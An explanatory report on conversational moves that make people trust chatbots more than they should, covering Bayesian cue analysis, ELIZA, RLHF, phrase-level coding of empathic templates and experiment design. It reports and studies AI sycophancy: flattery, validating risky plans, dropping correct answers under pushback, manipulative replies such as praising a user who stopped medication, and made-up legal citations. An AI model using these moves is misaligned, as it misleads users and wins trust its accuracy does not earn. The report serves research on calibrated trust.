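# Conversational moves that make people trust language models more than they should

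## What it means for a chatbot to win trust it has not earned

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in conversational prose, and people judge the answers partly by how they sound. A reply may restate the user's words, copy their style, praise them, sympathise with them or sound very sure. Each of these is a conversational move, something a reply does that a reader could mark in the text. Some moves raise people's trust in an answer whether or not it is right. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety have studied which moves do this, by how much, and whether how companies train chatbots encourages them.

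Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. A chatbot could reply, "Yes, if you reheat it until it steams." It could also reply, "Oh no, what a thing to find after such a long day! You're smart to ask first. You can be completely confident about this: yes, if you reheat it until it steams." Both replies are wrong, because *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium common in rice, can leave a toxin that survives reheating.

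The second reply is four times as long but adds no information about rice. It cites no source and gives no reason, and its sympathy and praise are about the person asking. The claim of certainty is harder to judge. It would be excellent evidence if the chatbot sounded sure only when it was right, but nobody can tell from a single reply how the chatbot sounds when it is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

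The usual definitions come from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described trust in automation as an attitude and reliance on it as a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) applies the distinction to people who ask chatbots about their health. In the rice case, trust is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be right, and reliance is eating the rice. Over-reliance is adopting a wrong answer.

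People's attitudes toward an AI system can change separately from how much they rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affected how much people relied on AI systems but not how much they trusted them. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes an experiment in which participants decided, with input from an AI voice agent, what to do after a restaurant had undercharged them. They liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the robotic one, so asking which agent they liked would not have shown which one influenced them more.

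Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) break it into ability, benevolent intention and integrity of process. Users do not observe these directly but infer them from cues such as an explanation, a layout or a turn of phrase. For a factual question, the ability that matters most is how often the system answers that kind of question correctly.

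*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports wide agreement among philosophers that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". We rely on both friends and shelves, for example, but only a friend can betray us. To measure how a conversational move affects belief, it is enough to define trust as the probability a person assigns to an answer being right.

### How much belief a cue deserves

Take the share of right answers in which a cue appears, and divide it by the share of wrong answers in which it appears. Statisticians call the result a likelihood ratio. At a ratio of 1 the cue turns up equally often in both and carries no information about correctness. A cheap cue is one whose ratio is close to 1. (Liao and Sundar recommend the use of "expensive" cues, which cost the makers of a system something to produce and so help to keep deceivers out.)

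Bayes's rule then gives the belief that the cue justifies:

odds of being right, after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Unearned trust is the part of a person's trust in an answer that the evidence for its correctness does not justify. Suppose a model gets 70% of some kind of question right, and uses confident wording in 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 630 right ones and 270 wrong ones are worded confidently, so a confident answer is still only 70% likely to be right. If users give confident answers an 85% chance of being right, 15 of those percentage points are unearned trust.

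If the confident wording instead appears in 90% of right answers and only 60% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the odds rise from 7:3 to 10.5:3, so belief should rise to about 78%. The same users are still at 85%, so only about 7 percentage points of their trust are unearned.

| Cue appears in right answers | Cue appears in wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Justified belief | Unearned points if users are at 85% |
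|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.0 | 70% | 15 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 78% | 7 |
| 90% | 37% | 2.4 | 85% | 0 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 61% | 24 |

The last row is the worst case because the cue is more common in wrong answers, so a reader who sees it should believe the answer less.

The absence of a cue can also be informative. In the 90/60 case, 70 of the answers without confident wording are right and 120 are wrong, so a reader should give each of them only a 37% chance of being right. Editing all of that model's answers to sound equally sure would remove this useful information.

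Jacovi and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reach a compatible view without the arithmetic. They imagine a model that does no better than chance on a two-way choice overall, but is right more often on some recognisable types of case than on others. A user who learns the pattern can sensibly trust the model on those cases, although its overall accuracy has not changed. On their account, trust in correctness requires that users have access to the patterns that separate right answers from wrong ones, and a cue with a ratio of 1 provides no such pattern.

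Their work also shows that the subtraction can miss unearned trust. If someone's trust starts at 50% and a compliment raises it to the correct level of 70%, the subtraction gives zero unearned trust. Jacovi and colleagues would still call that trust unwarranted, because they define trust as warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Liao and Sundar explain that one can test for this by changing the trustworthiness and seeing whether trust follows. For example, a researcher could make the model worse at food safety without changing its manner. If the person's trust stays at 70%, the compliment is causing it.

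### Why people respond to cheap cues

Checking a claim takes time and knowledge, so people often judge it by the signs of quality around it. Liao and Sundar review research that found this with websites. In one survey of 2,500 people, respondents explaining why they trusted a site mentioned its "design look" most often.

A chatbot can win trust it has not earned by invoking an authority. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Some 31.9% of the chatbots' answers invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% gave a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of exchanges, though the transcripts cannot show how many checked it elsewhere. The study did not test whether the answers were true, so it cannot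 show how much, if at all, a phrase like "experts agree" should raise a user's confidence. Even a full citation may be fabricated. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a United States court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted judicial authorities that an AI system had made up.

Ease of reading has a similar effect. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that people take grammatical, relevant and smooth text as a sign of intelligence and reliability. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, but Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, conclude from the experimental literature that coherence and a confident tone can create an illusion of competence. This shortcut probably worked fairly well when people wrote all prose, because writing a fluent page about food poisoning usually took some knowledge of the subject. A language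 model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

People also respond to machines socially, and evidence of this predates the web. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that imitated a psychotherapist on a typewriter terminal. ELIZA looked for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. For "It seems that you hate me", it could match "you" and "me", take the words between them, and print "What makes you think I hate you". When a user typed that her boyfriend said she was depressed much of the time, ELIZA replied "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". The rule that produced this reply matched any of four words (sad, unhappy, depressed, sick) and copied the word into a ready-made sentence of sympathy.

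In 1966, ELIZA already used reflection, the restating of what a user has said, and stock sympathy, though it had almost no information about the world. Weizenbaum thought that users supplied the understanding it lacked. A patient whose psychiatrist answers a remark about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats" assumes the question has some purpose, and ELIZA's users assumed the same about the program's replies. Some of them, he reported, were very hard to convince that the program was not human. He saw a danger in how easily it maintained "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility".

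Thirty years later Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested flattery directly. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received sincere praise, insincere praise (flattery) or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the praise was unrelated to how well they had done, so in the terms above its likelihood ratio was 1. Compared with the generic-feedback group, they still reported better moods and rated their own performance, the interaction and the computer more highly. Their responses resembled those of the sincere-praise group. This is the cleanest early demonstration that a cue can influence people who know it is uninformative. But the sample was small, and the experiment measured feelings and ratings, so it did not establish that flattery makes anyone adopt a wrong answer.

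The wider theory behind it has held up less well. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that everyone treats computers socially, automatically and without noticing. In their best-known experiment, people rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, then denied having been polite. The experiment had 10 people in each group, and the average scores were 5.6 and 4.5. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

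Perhaps people respond socially only to machines that are still new to them, as Heyselaar suggests, or perhaps participants now assume that all computers share data, so they were polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will still respond socially to chatbots, which are newer and give richer social cues than a desktop machine. This is reasonable, but the 1990s results alone cannot confirm it, and Heyselaar did not retest flattery.

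### Where the moves come from in current chatbots

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that sycophancy in current systems, meaning excessive agreement with, praise of or validation of the user, comes from training data, training objectives and design choices, with no intention behind it. In their account, it is neither written by hand, as Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's sympathetic lines, nor driven by wanting something, as human flattery is. Explaining how training could produce this habit requires four pieces of technical background.

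A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts a huge body of existing writing. At this stage the model can continue a question in many ways, only one of which is a helpful answer.

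Preference data record human choices between replies. A rater reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. The record includes the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not necessarily the rater's reason. A rater who chose the second rice reply because it was kind can leave the same record as one who chose it after looking up the bacterium and getting it wrong.

A reward model learns from these records to give any reply a numerical score. In the standard set-up, the difference between two scores predicts which reply a rater would choose:

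probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either one. If one response leads by a point, the predicted chance that the person chooses it is about 73%. Developers adjust the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Any feature that helps predict those choices, including an apology or an exclamation mark, can affect the score.

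Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to change the language model. The model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from changing too much. If the reward model scores the sympathetic rice reply above the flat one, training makes sympathy more likely, and nothing in that comparison limits the effect to correct answers. Whether real raters reward the moves, and how strongly, is an empirical question. Developers also train on other signals, such as automatic checks of code and mathematics, which reward correctness more directly.

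### When warmth and confidence are no fault

Readers should still rely on a model's tone if it sounds sure when it is usually right and hesitant when it is often wrong, because tone is then a cue with a high likelihood ratio. Ryser and colleagues stress that undertrust is also harmful, because people who doubt a reliable system lose the help it could have given. The ratio may also differ between subjects. Confident wording might track correctness well in arithmetic and hardly at all in medicine, and a user who has learned to rely on it in arithmetic will carry the habit into medicine.

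The test also needs answers that somebody can mark right or wrong. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no such answer, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* notes that even for health questions, appropriate reliance is difficult to define and score.

People also value warmth for its own sake. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to a particular contract, and that correctness is only one possible contract. Someone who talks to a chatbot at night for company may be trusting it to be patient, and a patient reply keeps that contract. The problem arises when warmth also makes a claim more believable. A widow who asks about her pension and gets a gentle reply may value the gentleness and also, without noticing, believe the figure more. Only the extra belief is unearned trust, so an experimenter has to measure belief in the figure separately from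 liking for the reply.

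## Listing the moves and marking them in a reply

To test whether a move changes what people believe, a researcher must first be able to identify it in a reply. Suppose a tenant writes to a chatbot: "My landlord says she'll keep my deposit over a scratch that was there when I moved in. I'm furious, and I'm not paying my last month's rent." The table lists nine moves the chatbot could make. A model can make any of them without knowing anything about deposits, but each also has a version that would be justified in a good answer.

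| Move | What the reply does | Example | Why it costs the model nothing | How a reply could earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Restates what the user said, to show understanding | "So she's keeping your deposit over an old scratch." | The content is already in the user's message | It picks out a fact the answer depends on, or lets the user correct a misreading |
| Mirroring | Copies the user's vocabulary, tone, message length or spelling | "ugh, that's SO unfair" | Copying a style takes no knowledge of the subject | The familiar wording makes the answer easier to follow |
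| Validation | Tells the user that their feelings, views or actions are reasonable or right | "You have every right to do this." | It fits almost any complaint | It comes with a reason, and the model would disagree if the facts were different |
| Praise | Compliments the user or their work | "Great question! You're clearly very organised." | The model need not assess anything | It names a strength that weaker work would lack |
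| Hedged empathy | Offers sympathy so cautious that it commits to nothing | "That sounds like it could be hard." | It can hardly be wrong | It commits to a reading that the user could reject |
| Ready apology or concession | Gives way as soon as the user objects | "You're right, I apologise for the confusion." | The objection alone can prompt it | It identifies the mistake, and correct answers survive the same objection |
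| Confident tone | Presents the answer as certain | "You will definitely get it back." | The same words fit right and wrong answers | The model is right more often when it sounds sure |
| Extra detail and length | Adds material that does nothing to support the answer | A history of deposit law | More text takes no more knowledge | The user can check the details, and they affect what to do |
| Unsupportive citation | Points to a source that does not back the claim | "Tenants nearly always win," with a link to a page about mortgages | A plausible reference is easy to write | The source exists and supports the claim |

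A coder (the person who marks the text) can find most praise by reading the reply alone. The coder also needs the user's message to spot mirroring, and the earlier turns to spot a quick concession. To judge a citation, the coder has to open the source. A confident tone is easy to mark, but the coder has to check many answers to find out whether the model is right often enough to justify it.

### Marking a reply phrase by phrase

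*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a finer set of labels for replies that comfort people. Its ten "tactics" include paraphrasing (which this report calls reflection), validation, empowerment (praise and encouragement), emotional expression (phrases such as "I'm so sorry"), and reappraisal (offering a new way to see the situation). The other five are advice, information, questions, offers of personal help, and self-disclosure (mentioning a similar experience of one's own).

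Their coders labelled phrases instead of whole replies, because one sentence often makes two moves. In "It's understandable that you're furious", the first three words are validation and the rest is reflection. Each phrase gets at most one label, and neighbouring phrases with the same label count once. Under these rules, an invented answer to the tenant breaks up like this:

| Phrase | Label | Letter |
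|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry to hear that. | Emotional expression | X |
| It's completely understandable that | Validation | V |
| you're furious about losing your deposit over an old scratch. | Reflection (paraphrasing) | P |
| You're handling this really well. | Empowerment | E |
| Send her your photos from the day you moved in, | Advice | A |
| because dated photos show what state the flat was in. | Information | I |
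| Anyone would be angry about this. | Validation | V |
| Ask her for a written list of deductions, too. | Advice | A |

The reply becomes the string XVPEAIVA. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched such strings for patterns using regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to describe text. Square brackets match any one of the letters inside them. A plus sign means one or more of the preceding item, and a question mark means one or none. So `[PV]+` matches P, V, VP, PVPV or any other unbroken run of reflection and validation. A caret (`^`) means the match must begin at the start of the reply.

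Their shortest pattern is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. The reply may open with an expression of feeling. It then reflects and validates in any order, may add another expression of feeling or some encouragement, and gives a run of advice, information and reflection. This pattern matches the first six of the eight letters above, or 75% of the reply. The full template allows up to two more rounds, each consisting of `[VXER]+` (R is reappraisal) and another `[AIP]+`. One such round matches the final V and A, so the template covers the whole reply. If the chatbot had started with "Do you have photos from the day you moved in?", the template would not have matched any of the reply.

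The string doesn't show whether the advice is good. Advice to stop paying rent, which could lead to eviction, would also be marked A. To find out whether a move appears equally often in right and wrong answers, a researcher has to mark correctness separately.

### How often models follow the template

In their first study, Gueorguieva and colleagues took 101 posts by people seeking support on Reddit. Three models wrote 303 replies, 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290, and human coders marked them all. In the second study, three newer models wrote 2,962 replies to 1,000 posts. The researchers compared these with the top-voted human comment of at least 100 words on each post, and a language model did the marking.

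| Writer | Replies | Replies that fit the template | Average share of a fitting reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 101 | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 101 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 101 | 90% | 92% |
| Psychology graduates | 290 | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 962 | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1,000 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 1,000 | 60% | 81% |
| Reddit commenters | 1,000 | 6% | 90% |

The researchers built the template from the first study's replies, so it should fit them well. The second study is a fairer test, and the template still matched 60% to 83% of replies, depending on the model.

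Across the two studies, 95% to 100% of each model's replies included reflection and 89% to 96% included validation. In the first study, only 1% to 11% of each model's replies included questions. A reply that restates someone's problem without asking about it can give an impression of understanding but does little to check whether that understanding is right. The models never claimed a similar experience in the first study, while 17% of the graduates' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments did.

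These figures do not show how often chatbots use the moves in ordinary conversation. Each model was prompted to act as a peer supporter and write an "appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words, which encourages reflection and validation. One model with one prompt would also be expected to vary less than a thousand strangers, and a single person who wrote a hundred such replies might fall into a template too. The psychology graduates, who were told to write as a close friend, used reflection in 91% of their replies and fitted the template far more often than the Reddit commenters. Some of them may have learned the template in training, though Gueorguieva and colleagues could not rule out that a few had used AI. Raters found the first study's model replies more empathic than the human ones.

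### Checking that two people mark the same things

The percentages are only as good as the labels behind them. The usual way to check labels is to write a codebook with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases, and then have two people mark the same replies without consulting each other. Simple percentage agreement can mislead, because two people who marked at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

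kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders check 100 phrases for validation. Each finds it in 50, and they agree on 90 of the phrases. If each had placed 50 marks at random, they would have agreed about half the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Now suppose they check for apologies, each finds 10, and they again agree on 90 phrases. Random marking would produce 82% agreement because both coders leave most phrases unmarked, so kappa is only 0.44. Researchers conventionally describe a kappa above about 0.6 as substantial agreement.

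Kappa can be low for a rare move even when coders seldom disagree. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a chatbot in a randomized trial, therefore also reports a version of kappa adjusted for rarity. Ten of its twelve codes reached an ordinary kappa of at least 0.65, including validation at 0.72, and the two exceptions were the rarest.

For a yes-or-no label, the adjusted figure is twice the observed agreement minus one, or 0.80 in both examples above. But it can be high even when one coder is useless. If one coder marked 10 of 100 phrases as apologies and the other marked none, they would still agree on 90% of the phrases. The adjusted figure would again be 0.80, while ordinary kappa would be zero. Publishing both figures and the raw counts is safer.

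Researchers can also give coders more examples of a rare move. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations about suicidal thoughts, sampled extra replies that seemed to contain uncommon behaviours. It also hid from the human coder which chatbot had written each reply, so that the coder's opinion of a company could not affect the labels.

After computing agreement, the coders discuss their differences and revise the codebook. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), three annotators labelled 30 conversations and reached a kappa of 0.62, using a version of kappa for more than two coders. Two of the disagreements came from lapses of attention. Another exposed a gap in the codebook, so the team added a rule that just asking for an equation did not count as "Algebra". Kappa then rose to 0.72, but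 the annotators had already discussed the same conversations, so the second figure shows that they had settled their differences. Fresh conversations would be needed to show that the new rule works.

The three coders in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study met regularly to revise the definitions and dropped categories that rarely appeared, such as terms of endearment. They then marked 100 replies containing 787 sentences and reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa. They agreed less about the order of the labels. Turning one coder's string of labels into another's took 3.7 changes on average, in strings about 10.6 letters long. Some of these changes would not affect the template, because `[PV]+` treats P and V as interchangeable.

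### Labels that cause disagreement

Advice and offers of help are easier to label than validation and reappraisal. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the language model's labels with the human ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.91 for offers of help, 0.84 for advice, 0.59 for validation and 0.45 for reappraisal.

Comforting phrases are harder to label because they resemble one another. In the codebook, "That's hard" is validation, "Everything will be okay" is reappraisal, "You'll get through this" is empowerment and "I hope things get better for you" is emotional expression. "You must be terrified" is reflection, but the instructions for the language model classify "that must feel" as validation. Coders need rules like these to be consistent, but another team could reasonably choose different rules and report different percentages.

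Researchers studying trust also need to separate validation that acknowledges a feeling from validation that endorses an action. "Anyone would be angry about this" acknowledges the tenant's feeling, while "You're right not to pay" endorses a plan that could go badly. A coder can tell them apart by asking what would have to be true for the sentence to be correct. Acknowledging a feeling requires only that the person is understandably upset, whereas endorsing an action requires that the plan is a good one. "That makes sense" could be either, so the codebook needs a rule for it, such as checking what the user said just before.

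OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has used the document since October 2025 to instruct models to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress.

Hedges raise a similar problem. "You'll probably get it back, but if you signed an inventory that doesn't mention the scratch, she has a stronger case" is a real hedge because it identifies something that could make the answer wrong and that the tenant can check. "Every situation is different" is decorative because a model could attach it to any answer. A reply can also hedge selectively, for instance by casting doubt only on the reasons to keep paying rent. A coder can distinguish these by asking whether the hedge would still fit if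 the question changed, and whether it applies equally to evidence on both sides. Finally, the coder can test statistically whether hedges appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones, as useful hedges should.

Some labels may be too vague to keep. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* tried to record whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot. Kappa between the human coder and the language model that did the main coding was 0.28, and the researchers left the label out of their analysis. The coder and the model may have disagreed because a reply can keep talking kindly without either accepting or refusing such a wish.

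### Whether users notice the moves

Unlike trained coders, most users are trying to get something done and aren't looking for moves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how well users recognise "dark patterns", their term for manipulative or deceptive behaviour in a chatbot's replies. They showed 34 people 11 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair contained a dark pattern, and the other answered the same message without it. They then asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

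Only 17 of the 34 participants identified excessive flattery, and 19 identified padding (needless length or follow-up questions), but 29 recognised a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor and 31 recognised unrequested product recommendations. Participants objected quickly when a reply broke an obvious rule or wasted their time. They tended to miss moves that looked like ordinary politeness or thoroughness, and some paid little attention to how a reply was written once they had found the answer. Others trusted the chatbot's judgement over their own. One participant, shown a flattering estimate of the user's IQ, said she would assume the AI was right and that she was in the top 1–2%.

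In another scenario, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and felt they were on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply expressed pride in them. The neutral reply acknowledged that a search for meaning can feel empowering, then warned of the risk and recommended seeing a clinician. One participant found the manipulative reply heart-warming and felt deceived only after comparing it with the neutral one, a comparison users can rarely make outside an experiment.

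People probably recognise these patterns less often in everyday use than these figures suggest, because participants were asked to look for manipulation. But Shi and colleagues counted a pattern as recognised only if the participant called the reply manipulative, so someone who noticed the flattery but thought it harmless was counted as missing it. The participants were all under 30, and many studied computing or related subjects. Their self-rated understanding of AI was not clearly related to how many patterns they recognised.

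### What experts count as sycophancy

Many researchers study several of these moves together as sycophancy, but they mean different things by the word. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that use it for agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views and failing to question how they framed a problem. Du and colleagues include excessive alignment with a user's feelings, and point out that a sycophantic reply can be factually accurate.

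Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers in the field to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Several correspond to moves in the catalogue:

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 2.13 |
| Gives unwarranted praise | 1.74 |
| Affirms feelings as valid whether or not this is appropriate | 1.40 |
| Matches the user's certainty regardless of the evidence | 1.40 |
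| Hedges in favour of the user's opinion | 0.92 |
| Leaves out feedback that could hurt the user's feelings | 0.39 |
| Mirrors the user's communication style | −0.27 |

About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about what it is. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.18, where 1 means perfect consistency. The average over all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.96, because individual differences largely cancel out in a group that size. Some of the disagreement may come from the rating scale, since five respondents said afterwards that they had been unsure about its negative end. The main results held however the researchers treated those answers.

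The experts generally considered it sycophantic for a reply to favour the user's opinions, whether openly or through selective framing. For behaviours that concerned the user as a person, they counted open flattery as sycophantic but were close to neutral about deference or softened criticism. A test limited to what most experts call sycophancy could therefore leave out mirroring, even if mirroring raises trust.

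A stricter definition helps only partly. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift in the reply towards the user, and a resulting loss of quality. Three annotators applied this definition to 48 interactions and reached an alpha of 0.67 on the final verdict. They agreed least about whether the user had given a cue (alpha 0.46). Non-specialists also react differently to different parts of the category. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters associated a chatbot's excitement, but not its obsequiousness, with positive qualities.

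These differences can reverse a comparison between models. SycEval, which tests whether models give in when users dispute facts, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which looks for validation, indirectness and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing when people ask for advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues explain that the tests measure different behaviours, so both rankings could be right. They also note that OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, yet ELEPHANT still found the model substantially sycophantic when giving advice.

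## Designing a test on people

To find out whether a move changes what people believe, a researcher has to give some people a reply with the move and others the same reply without it, then compare what they do. Counting the moves in a model's replies doesn't show whether they have this effect.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people about a canoe floating in a swimming pool. If someone takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool, does the water level rise or fall? (It falls. A rock in the canoe displaces its own weight of water, but a rock on the bottom displaces only its own volume.) A test of praise could use the question like this:

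1. The computer decides at random whether the chatbot will praise this participant.
2. The participant answers "rise" and states her confidence.
3. The chatbot argues that the level falls, using the same argument with or without the praise.
4. She answers again and restates her confidence.
5. After the last question, she rates how much she trusts the chatbot.

The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for many questions, and the chatbot argues for the wrong answer on about half of them. Before collecting any data, she registers a plan for analysing it.

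### What goes wrong when a step is missing

The test questions need known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell over-reliance from good judgement. They should also be hard enough that people could believe either answer. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions with two options each and tried them on 90 students, who got 47% right. Even so, one of the false answers was hard to defend. The question asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles daily and fills it on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and a model that had to argue for day 5 stopped defending that answer in 54% of conversations.

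A researcher who doesn't record participants' first answers can't tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the chatbot agreed with it all along. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that reliance is visible only when the first answer and the advice differ, which leaves four possible outcomes. The last column gives their names in signal detection theory.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Signal detection name |
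|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance | Hit |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Under-reliance | Miss |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | False alarm |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance | Correct rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI at the right times. In 20 of them, people answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice. One drawback of this design is that people may cling to an answer they have just given. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compare against a separate group that gets no advice. If 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI's answer, and only 30% of people with advice do, the advice has reduced disagreement by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 25%.

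People sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues used each person's starting confidence to estimate how often this happens, assuming that someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone fully confident never would. A control group that answers twice without advice would measure this directly.

Researchers also have to assign the move at random and keep the rest of the reply the same. If praise is left to the model, it may go mostly to people who already agree with the model. If researchers just instruct the model to be warmer, its facts and arguments may change too. They can avoid both problems with a matched pair, which is two replies with the same factual content, only one of which contains the move, and by randomly assigning each person to one of them. Experimenters have tested praise and confident wording this way.

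If the advice in a test is always right, a participant who accepts everything gets a perfect score, and a move that made people more gullible would look like an improvement. Testing only wrong information makes general suspicion look like an improvement, as happened with the Bad News Game, which teaches people to recognise misinformation. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, tested 196 people on 18 fake headlines and concluded that the game made them better at spotting misinformation techniques. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 353 students, using 24 false posts and 8 true ones. The game reduced belief in the false posts by 0.58 standard deviations and in the true posts by 0.51. Players had become more suspicious of both kinds of post and were no better at telling them apart.

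An earlier study in India found that people were better at telling real headlines from fake ones after the game, but they saw different headlines before and after playing, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, used the same headlines but swapped the two sets for half of their 150 Indian participants, and found no such improvement. In a test of praise, the researcher should likewise give the praised and unpraised groups the same mix of questions.

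Ratings of trust can overstate or understate how much a model influences people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice, but they made similar donations whether they had talked to an AI, a human or nobody. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated an assistant that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its answer to the last question.

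To find out how well people handle advice, researchers need to watch them use it, not just ask them about it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, warnings about the risks of using chatbots for health questions lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their own decisions about when to rely on a chatbot. Neither result shows whether the warnings would have led anyone to follow bad advice less often. Chat logs don't show this either, because they mostly don't capture users' private beliefs and later decisions, as Biswas and Lin point out.

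Preregistration matters because most experiments offer several ways to claim success. Jones and colleagues predicted that an assistant's track record would matter more in a conversation than in a one-line hint. Their registered measure was whether people switched answers, and it showed no sign of this (p = .566). The result on a secondary measure, the change in confidence, was barely significant (p = .049). If they had chosen their main measure after seeing the results, they could have reported that their prediction was correct.

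### Sensitivity and criterion

People may accept more of a chatbot's right answers because they have become better at recognising them, or because they have become more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It assumes that a person finds each piece of advice more or less plausible, and accepts it if its plausibility passes some threshold. Right advice seems more plausible than wrong advice on average, but some wrong advice seems more plausible than some right advice.

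Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the person's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. When c is negative the person accepts advice readily, and when it is positive she resists it. Berger and colleagues calculate them like this:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

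c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Both count only cases in which the person first disagreed. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Here are three invented results:

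| Version of the reply | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| With praise | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| With a warning when the model is likely to be wrong | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

Praise and the warning raise acceptance of right advice by the same amount. But praise also raises acceptance of wrong advice, so c falls while d′ barely changes. A move that wins unearned trust should produce this pattern, since it works equally well whether the answer is right or wrong. The warning raises d′ because it gives people information about which answers to doubt.

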